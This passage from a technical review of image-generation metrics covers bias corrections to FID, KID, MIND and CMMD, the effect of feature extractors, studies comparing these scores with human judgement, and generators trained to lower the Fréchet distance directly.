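$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_n]=\mathrm{FID}+\frac{a_1}{n}+\frac{a_2}{n^2}+\dots$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on depend on the generator and the reference but not on $n$. In the simplest version, which Chen and colleagues analyse, the tester splits $N$ images into one third and two thirds, scores each part, and takes twice the score of the larger part minus the score of the smaller. The first bias term becomes

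$$2\cdot\frac{a_1}{2N/3}-\frac{a_1}{N/3}=\frac{3a_1}{N}-\frac{3a_1}{N}=0$$

The tester doesn't need to know $a_1$, so the method works even though its value differs for every generator. In the example with 2,048 features, the estimates from 50,000 and 100,000 samples combine to give $2\times1128.0-1133.7=1122.3$ for the distribution with the wrong means and $2\times1126.4-1136.2=1116.6$ for the one with the wrong covariances. Both results are within 2 points of the true scores, and the two distributions are now in the right order.

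Chong and Forsyth estimate the FID for infinitely many images by fitting a line. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID for 15 random subsets of different sizes $N$ and plot the results against $1/N$. The points lie close to a straight line, and its height at $1/N=0$ is the estimate. As a check, they use 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions agree well with direct measurements.

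Extrapolation makes the estimate noisier. In the split version, the variance is about nine times that of an ordinary FID from all $N$ images, because the larger part's error is doubled and the smaller part has few images. Reusing one pool for all the subsets adds much less variance. Chen and colleagues calculate that the 15-point line fit has about 1.34 times the variance of an ordinary FID. Chong and Forsyth also reduced the noise by feeding the generator evenly spread inputs from a Sobol sequence instead of independent random ones. For BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, this reduced the standard deviation of FID at 50,000 images from 0.056 to 0.042. These figures cover only the noise from drawing new images from a trained generator, and retraining the generator adds more.

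The terms after $a_1$ also leave an error. In the identity example with 50,000 images, the split version changes the false FID of 21 to about −0.5, which is much closer to zero, although a distance can't be negative.

### Higher-order corrections

Chen and colleagues improve on FID∞ with Variance-Aware Linear Extrapolation (VALE), which can cancel more terms and gives larger subsets more weight because their scores are less noisy. To cancel more terms, VALE fits a curve instead of a line. With scores at three or more sample sizes, a tester can choose weights that remove both $a_1/n$ and $a_2/n^2$, as VALE of order 2 does. Each further term requires at least one more sample size.

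The other method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), avoids creating the bias. Suppose someone wants to know $x^2$ but can only measure $x$ with random error. Squaring one measurement gives too large a result on average, because the square of the error is always positive. Multiplying two independent measurements gives $x^2$ on average, because their errors are unrelated. RTD applies this idea to the covariance:

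1. Use some of the images, 60% in the ImageNet tests, to compute a rough covariance.
2. Write the covariance part of the true FID as its value at the rough covariance plus a series of corrections. The second correction multiplies together two copies of the difference between the true and rough covariances, the third multiplies three copies, and so on.
3. Divide the remaining images into separate groups, and estimate each copy in a product from its own group.
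4. Add the corrections up to a point where the rest are negligible, then add the squared distance between the means.

Chen and colleagues prove how fast the errors grow, assuming that the features are Gaussian, the tester knows the reference exactly, and no direction has a variance above 1. The rates below omit constant factors.

| Method | Error with $n$ images and $d$ features |
|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^2/n$ |
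| FID∞ | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^3/n^2$ |
| VALE of order $k$ | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^{k+2}/n^{k+1}$ |
| RTD | $\sqrt{d/n}$ |

The term $\sqrt{d/n}$ is random noise and the other term is bias. To keep the error constant as $d$ grows, the number of images must grow like $d^2$ for the plug-in estimate, $d^{1.5}$ for FID∞ and $d$ for RTD.

No method can improve on RTD's rate by more than a constant factor. The proof uses two Gaussian generators whose variances are so close that $n$ samples aren't enough to distinguish them reliably, although their FIDs differ by more than twice the permitted error. An estimator that was accurate for both would distinguish them reliably, so no such estimator exists.

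The bias terms can cause large errors. In a test with 5,000 artificial Gaussian features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5, the plug-in estimate averaged 37.9 and FID∞ averaged −9.1. Second-order extrapolation gave 6.9, and RTD gave 4.9. This is a harsh test for extrapolation because the smallest subset had only 5,000 samples, the same as the number of features.

For the ImageNet test, Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images with each of the seven generators. The true FIDs are unknown, so they used RTD estimates from 300,000 images as the reference values and measured how far estimates from smaller samples were from these. The table gives the average error in points of FID.

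| Images | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE, order 2 | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With 10,000 images, second-order VALE was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD was the most accurate method at 50,000 images, even when FID∞ or the plug-in estimate set the standard instead of RTD, but the difference between errors of 0.08 and 0.10 is small compared with the variation across generators. RTD failed completely at 10,000 images, where its rough covariance came from only about 6,000 images and the later corrections became unstable. Most of the benefit comes from using any of these corrections at a sample size where it works. All of them took 2 seconds or less on average at 50,000 images.

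The corrections substantially change the FIDs of the best generators. DDO/EDM2-S, a diffusion model for 64-pixel images, has a published FID of 0.97 and a corrected one of 0.33. At 256 pixels, the GAN StyleGAN-XL falls from 2.30 to 1.58 and the autoregressive model VAR-d30 from 1.73 to 1.13. The 64-pixel StyleGAN-XL rises from 1.51 to 1.94, so differences in the evaluation procedure probably explain part of the gap between published and corrected figures. The order of the generators at each resolution stays the same. The FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's validation photographs probably also includes some bias, since there are only 50,000 of them.

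A bias shared by two FID scores cancels out when data is valued by the difference between them, but it distorts payments based on percentage change. Suppose a new archive lowers a generator's FID from 1.6 to 1.0, a fall of 38%. If bias adds 0.63 to each score, the true fall is from 0.97 to 0.37, or 62%. Shared bias also distorts payments based on changes in the square root of FID.

### Kernel Inception Distance

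Bińkowski and colleagues responded to the bias of FID by proposing a different score, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It uses the same Inception features but compares pairs of images, so it needs no covariance matrix. The similarity of two feature vectors $x$ and $y$ is

$$k(x,y)=\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{d}+1\right)^3$$

where $x\cdot y$ is the sum of the products of their matching features. A function like $k$ is called a kernel. For $m$ generated images with features $x_i$ and $n$ real images with features $y_j$, the KID estimate is

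$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The three parts are the average similarity of two generated images, the average similarity of two real images, and twice the average similarity of a generated image and a real one, which is subtracted from the sum of the first two. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value, so the total is zero on average.

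The KID estimate is unbiased because the first two sums leave out each image's similarity to itself. RTD also relies on the fact that products of independent measurements are correct on average. A single KID estimate can be negative, so errors in both directions can cancel. On the CIFAR-10 training and test photographs, KID was already close to zero with 2,000 images. The numbers of real and generated images can also differ without causing bias, which helps when the reference set is small.

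KID also compares more than the mean and covariance. The cube in its kernel makes it sensitive to skewness, meaning whether a feature has a longer tail on one side, but not to higher moments. The generator from the earlier example, which produces only −1 and +1, also matches the skewness of $N(0,1)$, so its KID is zero, just like its FID.

KID estimates are noisier than FID estimates. Bińkowski and colleagues trained several GANs on photographs of bedrooms, and the best one had a KID of 0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.002, or 7% of the score. Its FID was 31.95 with a standard deviation of 0.28, less than 1% of the score. The comparison favors FID a little, because each FID estimate used 25,000 images and each KID estimate used only 1,000. They kept the KID samples small because the number of pairs KID compares grows with the square of the number of images, and they averaged over 100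 samples to reduce the noise.

Noise is a greater problem when the generators are good, because their scores are close to zero. When KID was computed on handwritten digits with features from a small digit classifier instead of Inception, four of the six GANs scored 0.005 or 0.006, with standard deviations of 0.004 or 0.005. Single KID estimates from small samples couldn't separate them. Chong and Forsyth suggest this variance is the likely reason few researchers adopted KID.

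Still, KID's standard deviation gives a fair idea of how far an estimate may be from the truth, while FID's small standard deviation does not reflect its bias. KID estimates are also approximately Gaussian in large samples, so researchers can use a standard statistical test to check whether one generator is closer to the reference than another. Bińkowski and colleagues used such a test during training to decide when a GAN had stopped improving. A later score called CMMD also compares pairs but uses different features and a different kernel.

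### Monge Inception Distance

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Monge Inception Distance, which returns to optimal transport but avoids the large covariance matrix. The method compares the features along many random directions, one at a time. For each direction, it projects every feature vector onto that direction, so that each image becomes a single number. It then sorts the numbers for the generated images and for the real images separately, pairs them in order from smallest to largest, and averages the squared differences.

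For example, three generated images might give 3, 1 and 2, and three real ones 5, 2 and 3. After sorting, the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and the average squared difference is $(1+1+4)/3=2$. This pairing is the cheapest way to move one set of numbers onto the other, so the result is the exact squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two samples along that direction. With $M$ random directions $u_i$, the complete score is

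$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\mathrm{sort}(u_i\cdot X)_j-\mathrm{sort}(u_i\cdot Y)_j\big)^2$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the generated and real features. Berthet and colleagues found 100 to 1,000 directions sufficient. The factor $3d$, which is 6,144 for Inception, has no deeper meaning. They chose it so that the values would look like familiar FIDs.

If MIND is averaged over all directions and computed from unlimited samples, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It would therefore be above zero for the generator that produces only −1 and +1.

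Berthet and colleagues recommend computing MIND with 5,000 images instead of the usual 50,000, and report that 1,000 or 2,000 are informative during development. They tested MIND mainly on a diffusion model trained on 64-pixel ImageNet pictures. With 5,000 images, MIND reliably gave the model's output a worse score than a second sample of real photographs, while FID needed more than 10,000 to do the same. MIND also closely tracked the 50,000-image FID throughout training, especially in the later stages. Once the features are available, computing MIND for 5,000 images is more than 100 times as fast as computing FID, although generating the images usually takes far longer than either.

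Much of this advantage comes from avoiding FID's covariance matrix, so other scores that avoid it also benefit. When Berthet and colleagues ranked five stages of the model's training, a kernel distance similar to KID and a version of FID computed along random directions both did about as well as MIND. FID did worse than MIND at detecting small amounts of blur, faint squares and a few celebrity portraits mixed into ImageNet, but the kernel distance matched MIND on all three once there were at least 5,000 images.

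MIND was harder to manipulate than FID or the kernel distance in a test by Berthet and colleagues. They took 4,096 copies of one picture and altered the pixels, with no visible change, to bring the mean and covariance of the features close to those of real photographs. FID fell to 11% of its original value, the kernel distance to 12% and MIND to 31%, so all three scores improved greatly even though the pictures still looked identical.

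MIND is also a plug-in estimate, and it is biased upward because two samples from the same distribution never match perfectly after sorting. The bias should be much smaller than FID's, because MIND doesn't estimate millions of correlations. In the identity example with 5,000 images on each side, errors in the mean and standard deviation along each direction add about 3.7 to MIND after scaling, while FID would be roughly 400. But a small bias can still differ between generators, and the tests followed one model as it improved. They are good evidence that MIND can monitor training with few images. They are weaker evidence that it can separate two finished generators of similar quality, which comparing two good datasets would require.

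## Which features the score uses and whether it tracks human judgement

MIND, KID and the corrected versions of FID compare two sets of features in different ways, but they normally take those features from the same network, Inception-v3. If the features leave out something that people notice in a picture, a better formula or a larger sample cannot restore it. Whether a lower FID means better images therefore depends heavily on what the features contain.

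### What the Inception features contain

Inception-v3 was trained only to tell ImageNet's classes apart, so nothing in its training encouraged it to keep information that didn't help with that. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that the network's features correspond almost directly to those classes, since only one simple layer separates the two.

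"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" measures which parts of an image affect FID by adding one image to 49,999 others from StyleGAN2 and calculating how strongly the FID of the whole set depends on each position in the added image. For face photographs, the most sensitive areas were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception assigned the portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard", and FID was most sensitive where those objects appeared. The results were more sensible for pictures of cats, because ImageNet has several cat classes, though some of the sensitivity still lay in the background, for example around a washbasin.

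FID could be sensitive to the wrong part of a picture and still rank generators correctly, because a generator that draws good faces might also draw good seat belts. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore tested whether they could lower FID by matching ImageNet classes alone.

### Lowering FID without better pictures

In one experiment, researchers counted how many real images Inception assigned to each class. They then generated images and discarded any whose class was already full, until the generated set had the same class counts as the real one. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets, although the generator had not changed.

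A stronger version of the test assigned a weight to each of 250,000 generated images, adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. The last column of the table gives the change in the Fréchet distance when CLIP computes the features. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, not to sort them into ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
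|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| LSUN cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| LSUN cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| LSUN places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The selected pictures looked no better, even though FID fell by 60%, which would normally count as a breakthrough. The tenth of the faces with the largest weights and the tenth with the smallest both contained realistic and visibly flawed pictures in roughly equal proportions. KID improved just as much as FID, which is unsurprising because it uses the same features.

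To address the objection that CLIP features may simply respond less to any improvement, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two GANs trained on faces, StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN. The two had similar FIDs and similar variety, but Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces. With CLIP features, the Fréchet distance was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2, so these features can register a large difference in quality. The developers of Projected FastGAN had also found in their own study that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces.

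The likely cause is that Projected FastGAN's second network, which separates real from generated images, builds on a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. This probably pushed the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-related details that FID measures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that something similar can happen when people use an ImageNet classifier to choose training images. If so, training on a dataset filtered this way would give a better FID than the quality of the generated images justifies.

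FID is still useful for following a single training run or comparing settings of the same model, and very high values reliably indicate failed training. It is most likely to mislead when two generators differ enough in design or training that one reproduces ImageNet-related details better. Using the same generator design to value different datasets removes one source of such differences, but the datasets themselves can still cause them.

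### The 2023 test with human judges

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest early comparison of these scores with human judgement. The team generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, which covered four collections: CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), ImageNet, bedrooms and faces. More than 1,000 paid participants then gave 207,000 responses. For each response, a participant saw either a training photograph or a generated image and decided whether it was real or fake. The human error rate is the share of images that people judged wrongly, so a higher rate means more realistic pictures.

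Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on every collection except faces, where they did about as well as GANs. But GANs often had the better FID. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate.

A lack of variety in diffusion models' images does not fully explain this mismatch, although FID penalises it and the human error rate measures only realism. Stein and colleagues measured the variety within each ImageNet class and found that, in important cases, models with better FIDs matched the variety of the training data less well. GigaGAN, for example, was further from it than most diffusion models but had a better FID. They also found that participants did not mistake unusual photographs for fakes.

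They then repeated the calculations with eight other feature extractors. With the same extractor, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance ranked the models almost identically. Changing the extractor changed the rankings much more. The statistical corrections to FID improve the estimate of a distance, but on these models they hardly affected how well it agreed with human judgement.

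Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on a large collection of images without class labels. The resulting score, often called FD-DINOv2, uses the same Fréchet formula as FID. In their tests, DINOv2 responded to the structure of the whole picture as well as the main objects, while Inception responded mostly to a single object. FD-DINOv2 agreed much better with the human judgements, but it gave more weight to realism than to variety. For example, one version of the diffusion model DiT still scored very well with a setting that made its images more realistic but much more alike within each class.

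The study is limited evidence about current generators. It covered only 8 to 13 models per collection, all from 2023 or earlier, and used the version of each model with the lowest FID. None of the models had trained on data from outside its benchmark, so the study also provides little evidence about large text-to-image systems.

### CLIP features and CMMD

Text-to-image models can draw almost anything, which makes a network trained on 1,000 classes an even less obvious judge. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed a score called CMMD, short for CLIP maximum mean discrepancy. It replaces Inception with a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images, and the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance:

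$$\mathrm{CMMD}=1000\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]\Big)$$

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=10$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two generated images, and $y$ and $y'$ those of two real ones. The structure is the same as in KID except for the kernel, and the same unbiased estimate from pairs of images works for both. This kernel equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The factor of 1,000 makes the results easier to read.

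With this kernel, the exact distance is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the earlier example with four clouds, the kernel distance rose from 0 to 245 as the clouds moved apart, while the Fréchet distance stayed at zero.

That advantage may be small for real CLIP features. If the software scales each feature vector to length 1, as is common with CLIP, no two vectors are more than 2 apart. With $\sigma=10$, the kernel is then almost exactly $1-\|x-y\|^2/200$, and CMMD is about ten times the squared distance between the two means. It would then hardly respond to differences in spread, which FID does measure. Any better agreement with human judgement would have to come mainly from the CLIP features.

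Jayasumana and colleagues tested whether FID and CMMD rise as pictures get worse. They used VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and reconstructs it, and added increasing noise to the compressed version. CMMD rose at every level, but FID fell over the first few, as if slight damage had improved the pictures. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues had seen FID rise steadily, but they damaged the pixels directly. Noise in the compressed version causes subtler distortions, which are probably closer to a modern generator's mistakes.

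They also compared two versions of Muse, Google's text-to-image model, which refines its pictures in steps. One ran the full 24 steps for the basic picture and 8 for the high-resolution picture, while the other stopped after 20 and 3. Three people rated each pair of images for 1,633 prompts.

| Version of Muse | Preferred by raters | FID | FID∞ | KID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.5% | 21.40 | 20.16 | 0.0105 | 0.721 |
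| Stopped early | 6.9% | 18.42 | 17.19 | 0.0080 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all four scores, so only CMMD agreed with the raters. The raters' preference was overwhelming, and extrapolating FID to unlimited images didn't change its ranking. But this is a single pair of models, and Jayasumana and colleagues chose it knowing that FID was better for the versions that stopped early. The comparison shows that FID can be badly wrong about an obvious difference, but not how often that happens.

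### How much the choice of extractor matters

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) compares these alternatives on the four collections from 2023. The table shows how each score correlates with the human error rate. The ideal correlation is −1, because pictures with a lower score should fool more people. SimCLRv2, like DINOv2, is a network trained without class labels.

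| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, with Inception features | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 features | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| Fréchet distance, SimCLRv2 features | −0.37 | 0.52 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| CMMD | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |

On ImageNet, where researchers compete hardest for a low FID, a lower FID went with slightly less convincing images. Scores based on DINOv2 features matched human judgement much better, both there and on bedroom images. SimCLRv2 is also trained without class labels but did poorly, so training without labels is not enough to make a network's features suitable.

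These correlations are rough because each is computed from a small number of generators. The ImageNet correlation of −0.76 comes from 11 generators, and its standard 95% interval runs from about −0.93 to −0.29. With nine face generators, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 or larger in magnitude to be statistically significant, and none of the four scores reached that. So there is good evidence for preferring DINOv2 to Inception on ImageNet and bedrooms, but none for faces.

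Some problems may also remain after changing the extractor. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice. For example, giving similar features to a sharp and a blurred photograph of a dog helps a network recognise the dog in both. Many extractors also average their features over all positions in the image, which can hide a small flaw such as a malformed hand. CLIP and DINO versions of FID have both weaknesses to some degree.

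Ristori and colleagues try to avoid general-purpose features by training a small classifier for each generator to separate its images from real ones. Their score combines the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels influenced its decisions. The score's correlation with human error ranged from −0.69 to −0.96, and was −0.90 on faces. It takes longer to compute, about 35 minutes per generator in their tests against 25 for a Fréchet distance with DINOv2, and so far the evidence comes from the same older models.

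Some of FID's disagreement with human judgement is unrelated to the feature extractor. When Lee and Kim switched to DINOv2, the shift from COCO's cluttered scenes to simpler pictures remained the largest single part of the distance, at 14% of the total. Lee and Pak (2026) also report in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* that the effect of the reference set persists with DINOv2 features and with a kernel distance.

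### Training a generator to lower its FID

A score that only roughly matches human judgement can work well until people optimise for it. For years, researchers optimised FID indirectly by keeping the designs and settings that lowered it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, by Jiawei Yang and colleagues, describes a way to optimise it directly, which is a much harder test of whether lower FID means better pictures.

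FID was difficult to train on directly because a useful estimate needs tens of thousands of images, but training adjusts a generator after each batch of perhaps 1,000. Each adjustment depends on the gradient, the effect of every weight in the generator on the score, and computing it for 50,000 images at every step would take far too much memory and time. When Yang and colleagues estimated FID from single batches of 1,024 images, training made their generator worse, and its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

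Their method, FD-loss, estimates the score from many images but computes the gradient from only a few. In one version, the program stores the features of the last 50,000 generated images. At each step:

1. The generator produces 1,024 new images, and their features replace the oldest 1,024 in the store.
2. The program computes the Fréchet distance between all 50,000 stored features and the real ones.
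3. It treats the older features as fixed numbers and calculates how changes to the new images would lower the distance.
4. It adjusts the generator accordingly.

The default version doesn't store features at all. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and a running average $M$ of the products of feature pairs, and updates them with each batch:

$$\mu_t=\beta\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}}$$

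The covariance is $M_t-\mu_t\mu_t^{\top}$. With $\beta=0.999$, each new batch has a weight of 0.1%, and its influence fades over roughly a thousand steps. The program uses only the mean and covariance of the real images, which it computes once before training.

FD-loss lowered the generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.89 with the 50,000-image store, and to 0.81 with the running averages. The largest versions of three generator designs all reached 0.72, less than half the 1.68 that real ImageNet validation photographs score.

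Yet people can still tell generated images from real photographs. Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same ImageNet class, and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. Some of the 2,929 votes compared two generators, and others compared a generator with real photographs. Even the most successful generator lost to the real photographs more often than it won. The study did not test the generators with an FID of 0.72, but it used others trained on several kinds of features, and the best of these had an FID of 0.77. FID on ImageNet is therefore saturated. It can keep falling below the value for real photographs, but it then no longer indicates how much room for improvement remains.

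One bad picture can decide how people vote on a whole grid, a weakness that Stein and colleagues had criticised in another study. This could exaggerate the advantage of the real photographs, but it wouldn't explain why the generators get so much better FID scores than the photographs do.

### A ratio averaged over six networks

Because a generator can do well in one feature space and badly in others, Yang and colleagues also report FDr⁶. For each of six networks, they divide the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of the real validation photographs, and then average the six ratios:

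$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\text{training})}$$

The validation photographs score exactly 1. The networks are Inception, ConvNeXt (a newer classifier), DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP2 (trained, like CLIP, on captioned images) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures).

The table shows the results of training the same small generator, pMF-B, to reduce the Fréchet distance in different feature spaces. None of these runs used CLIP for training, so the last column is an independent check.

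| Features used in training | FID | FDr⁶ | Ratio with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training on SigLIP2 features more than doubled the FID but halved the distance measured with CLIP. Yang and colleagues judged that generators trained on the newer features drew objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID. Someone choosing by FID would have rejected those generators. The researchers made this visual comparison themselves, since the human study didn't include generators trained on a single kind of feature.

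FDr⁶ averages six very unequal ratios. For the original pMF-B, the Inception ratio is 1.98 and the SigLIP2 ratio is 31.03. SigLIP2 and CLIP together account for about two thirds of the average and Inception for 2%, so FDr⁶ mostly measures distance in the features of two networks trained on captions. Yang and colleagues describe it as a more robust automatic score than FID, not as a replacement for human evaluation.

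The two scores disagreed most sharply on JiT-B, a diffusion model. Training on Inception features cut its FID from 3.71 to 0.76, while its FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the training also cut the number of steps JiT-B needs to generate an image from 50 to one. Some loss of quality would be natural with so much less computation, but anyone relying on FID would have concluded that the one-step generator was far better.

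For generators that already worked in one step, training on Inception features alone improved both FID and FDr⁶ at every size tested. The largest pMF model's FDr⁶, for example, fell from 6.87 to 4.86. Training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together improved both scores for all the generators, including JiT-B, which reached an FID of 1.00 and an FDr⁶ of 5.53. In the human study, voters preferred the generators trained this way to the original ones in all three designs. So optimising a distributional score can produce real improvements, especially when the score draws on several kinds of features.

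In a deliberate stress test, Yang and colleagues optimised only the Inception-based scores, adding the Inception Score to FID, and raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to 100 times its usual value. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for real validation photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and its FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

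### Features that change during training

Gao and colleagues, who developed *AdvFD* in August 2026, call this problem Fréchet hacking. They left a generator unchanged and learned a single pattern of noise to add to all of its pictures. The noise was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also followed JiT-B through training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its distance with Inception features fell by 29%, but its distance with CLIP features rose by 8.5%, so by this independent measure, training that had helped earlier was now making the pictures worse.

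Their explanation is that a fixed network always ignores the same things, so a generator can leave those errors uncorrected, or even enlarge them, at no cost. Adding more fixed networks narrows the gap without closing it. AdvFD instead adds a network whose features change during training. It alternates between two steps:

1. The generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distances in the fixed feature spaces and in the adjustable one.
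2. The adjustable network learns to increase the distance between the real images and the generator's current output.

AdvFD resembles GAN training, except that the second network supplies features instead of classifying each image as real or generated. That network could increase the Fréchet distance just by making all its features larger, without revealing any new difference between the real and generated images. AdvFD therefore rescales the features at each step so that those of the real images always have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. When Gao and colleagues removed this rescaling, the FID of JiT-B rose to 10.69.

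With it, AdvFD improved on FD-loss for every generator they tested. To check for hacking, they also averaged the distance ratios over just ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks that the fixed part of the training didn't use.

| Generator | Method | FID | FDr⁶ | Average of three unused networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B | AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
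| JiT-H | FD-loss | 0.75 | 2.65 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H | AdvFD | 0.72 | 1.80 | 2.93 |
| pMF-H | FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H | AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

The gains are large for JiT and modest for pMF. They extend to networks that were not used in training, so they are unlikely to be just another form of hacking. The best result in the last column is still 2.5 times the value for real photographs, even though its FID is less than half of theirs. These figures also measure agreement with other networks, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

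### What this means for choosing by the score

Choosing the dataset with the lowest FID is a mild form of optimisation. Suppose that differences in FID between datasets have two independent Gaussian parts of equal size, one that people can see in the pictures and one that they can't. A dataset that scores 2 points better than average is then, on average, only 1 point better in the part that people can see. Choosing the best of 1,000 datasets instead of the best of 10 roughly doubles both the expected visible improvement and the amount by which the score overstates it.

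Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got their 72% drop in FID just by choosing among existing pictures, which shows that selection alone can exploit the features. Choosing training data affects the score less directly, because a generator has to learn from the data before anyone scores its output. Someone comparing five archives therefore has little opportunity to exploit the score by accident. The danger is greater when a program searches thousands of possible subsets, or when contributors know how the buyer calculates their payment. A portrait archive might then earn more by matching the number of seat belts and bow ties in the reference set than by supplying better portraits.

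*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as most trustworthy when the tester controls the extractor, the image processing, the sample size and the task. A buyer comparing datasets can control all four, which prevents accidental differences between the scores. But if the extractor doesn't capture malformed hands, the scores won't reflect them for any dataset, even with a fixed procedure.

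A better safeguard is to check the selected dataset with a measure that wasn't used to select it. A buyer who selects with Inception features could compare the leading candidate datasets again with DINOv2 features, then ask people to judge images from generators trained on them. If the buyer repeats the search until the DINOv2 score also improves, that score becomes part of the selection and is no longer an independent check.

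## Fidelity, diversity and copying in a single number

Even with better features, a Fréchet or kernel distance is a single number. If a generator trained on one archive scores worse than a generator trained on another, its images may look less realistic, or they may look realistic but cover less of the variety in the reference set. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't measure novelty, that is, whether the generated images are more than copies of the training images. Researchers have proposed separate measures for realism, variety and novelty.

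### Precision and recall

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) measures fidelity and diversity separately. Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated images that fall inside the region of feature space where real images lie. Recall measures diversity as the share of real images that fall inside the region where generated images lie.

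Nobody knows the exact regions, so the method approximates them with balls. The ball around a real feature vector $x_i$ reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real ones, so it is small where real images are common and large where they are rare. The balls around the generated vectors $y_j$ work in the same way. With $N$ real and $M$ generated images,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{M}\,\#\{j: y_j \text{ lies in the ball of some } x_i\},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: x_i \text{ lies in the ball of some } y_j\}$$

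where $\#$ counts the members of a set. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use 50,000 images of each kind, $k=3$, and features from VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier.

A small example with one feature and $k=2$ shows how outliers affect these measures. Suppose the real images lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with an outlier at 10. The radii of their balls are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 8. A poor generator produces 0.5, 6, 7 and 14. The last three are far from any real image, but the outlier's ball stretches from 2 to 18 and contains all three. The ball around 0 contains 0.5, so precision is 1. The generated images are also far apart, so their balls are large. The ball around 0.5 reaches from −6 to 7 and the one around 6 reaches from 0.5 to 11.5. Together they contain all five real images, so recall is also 1.

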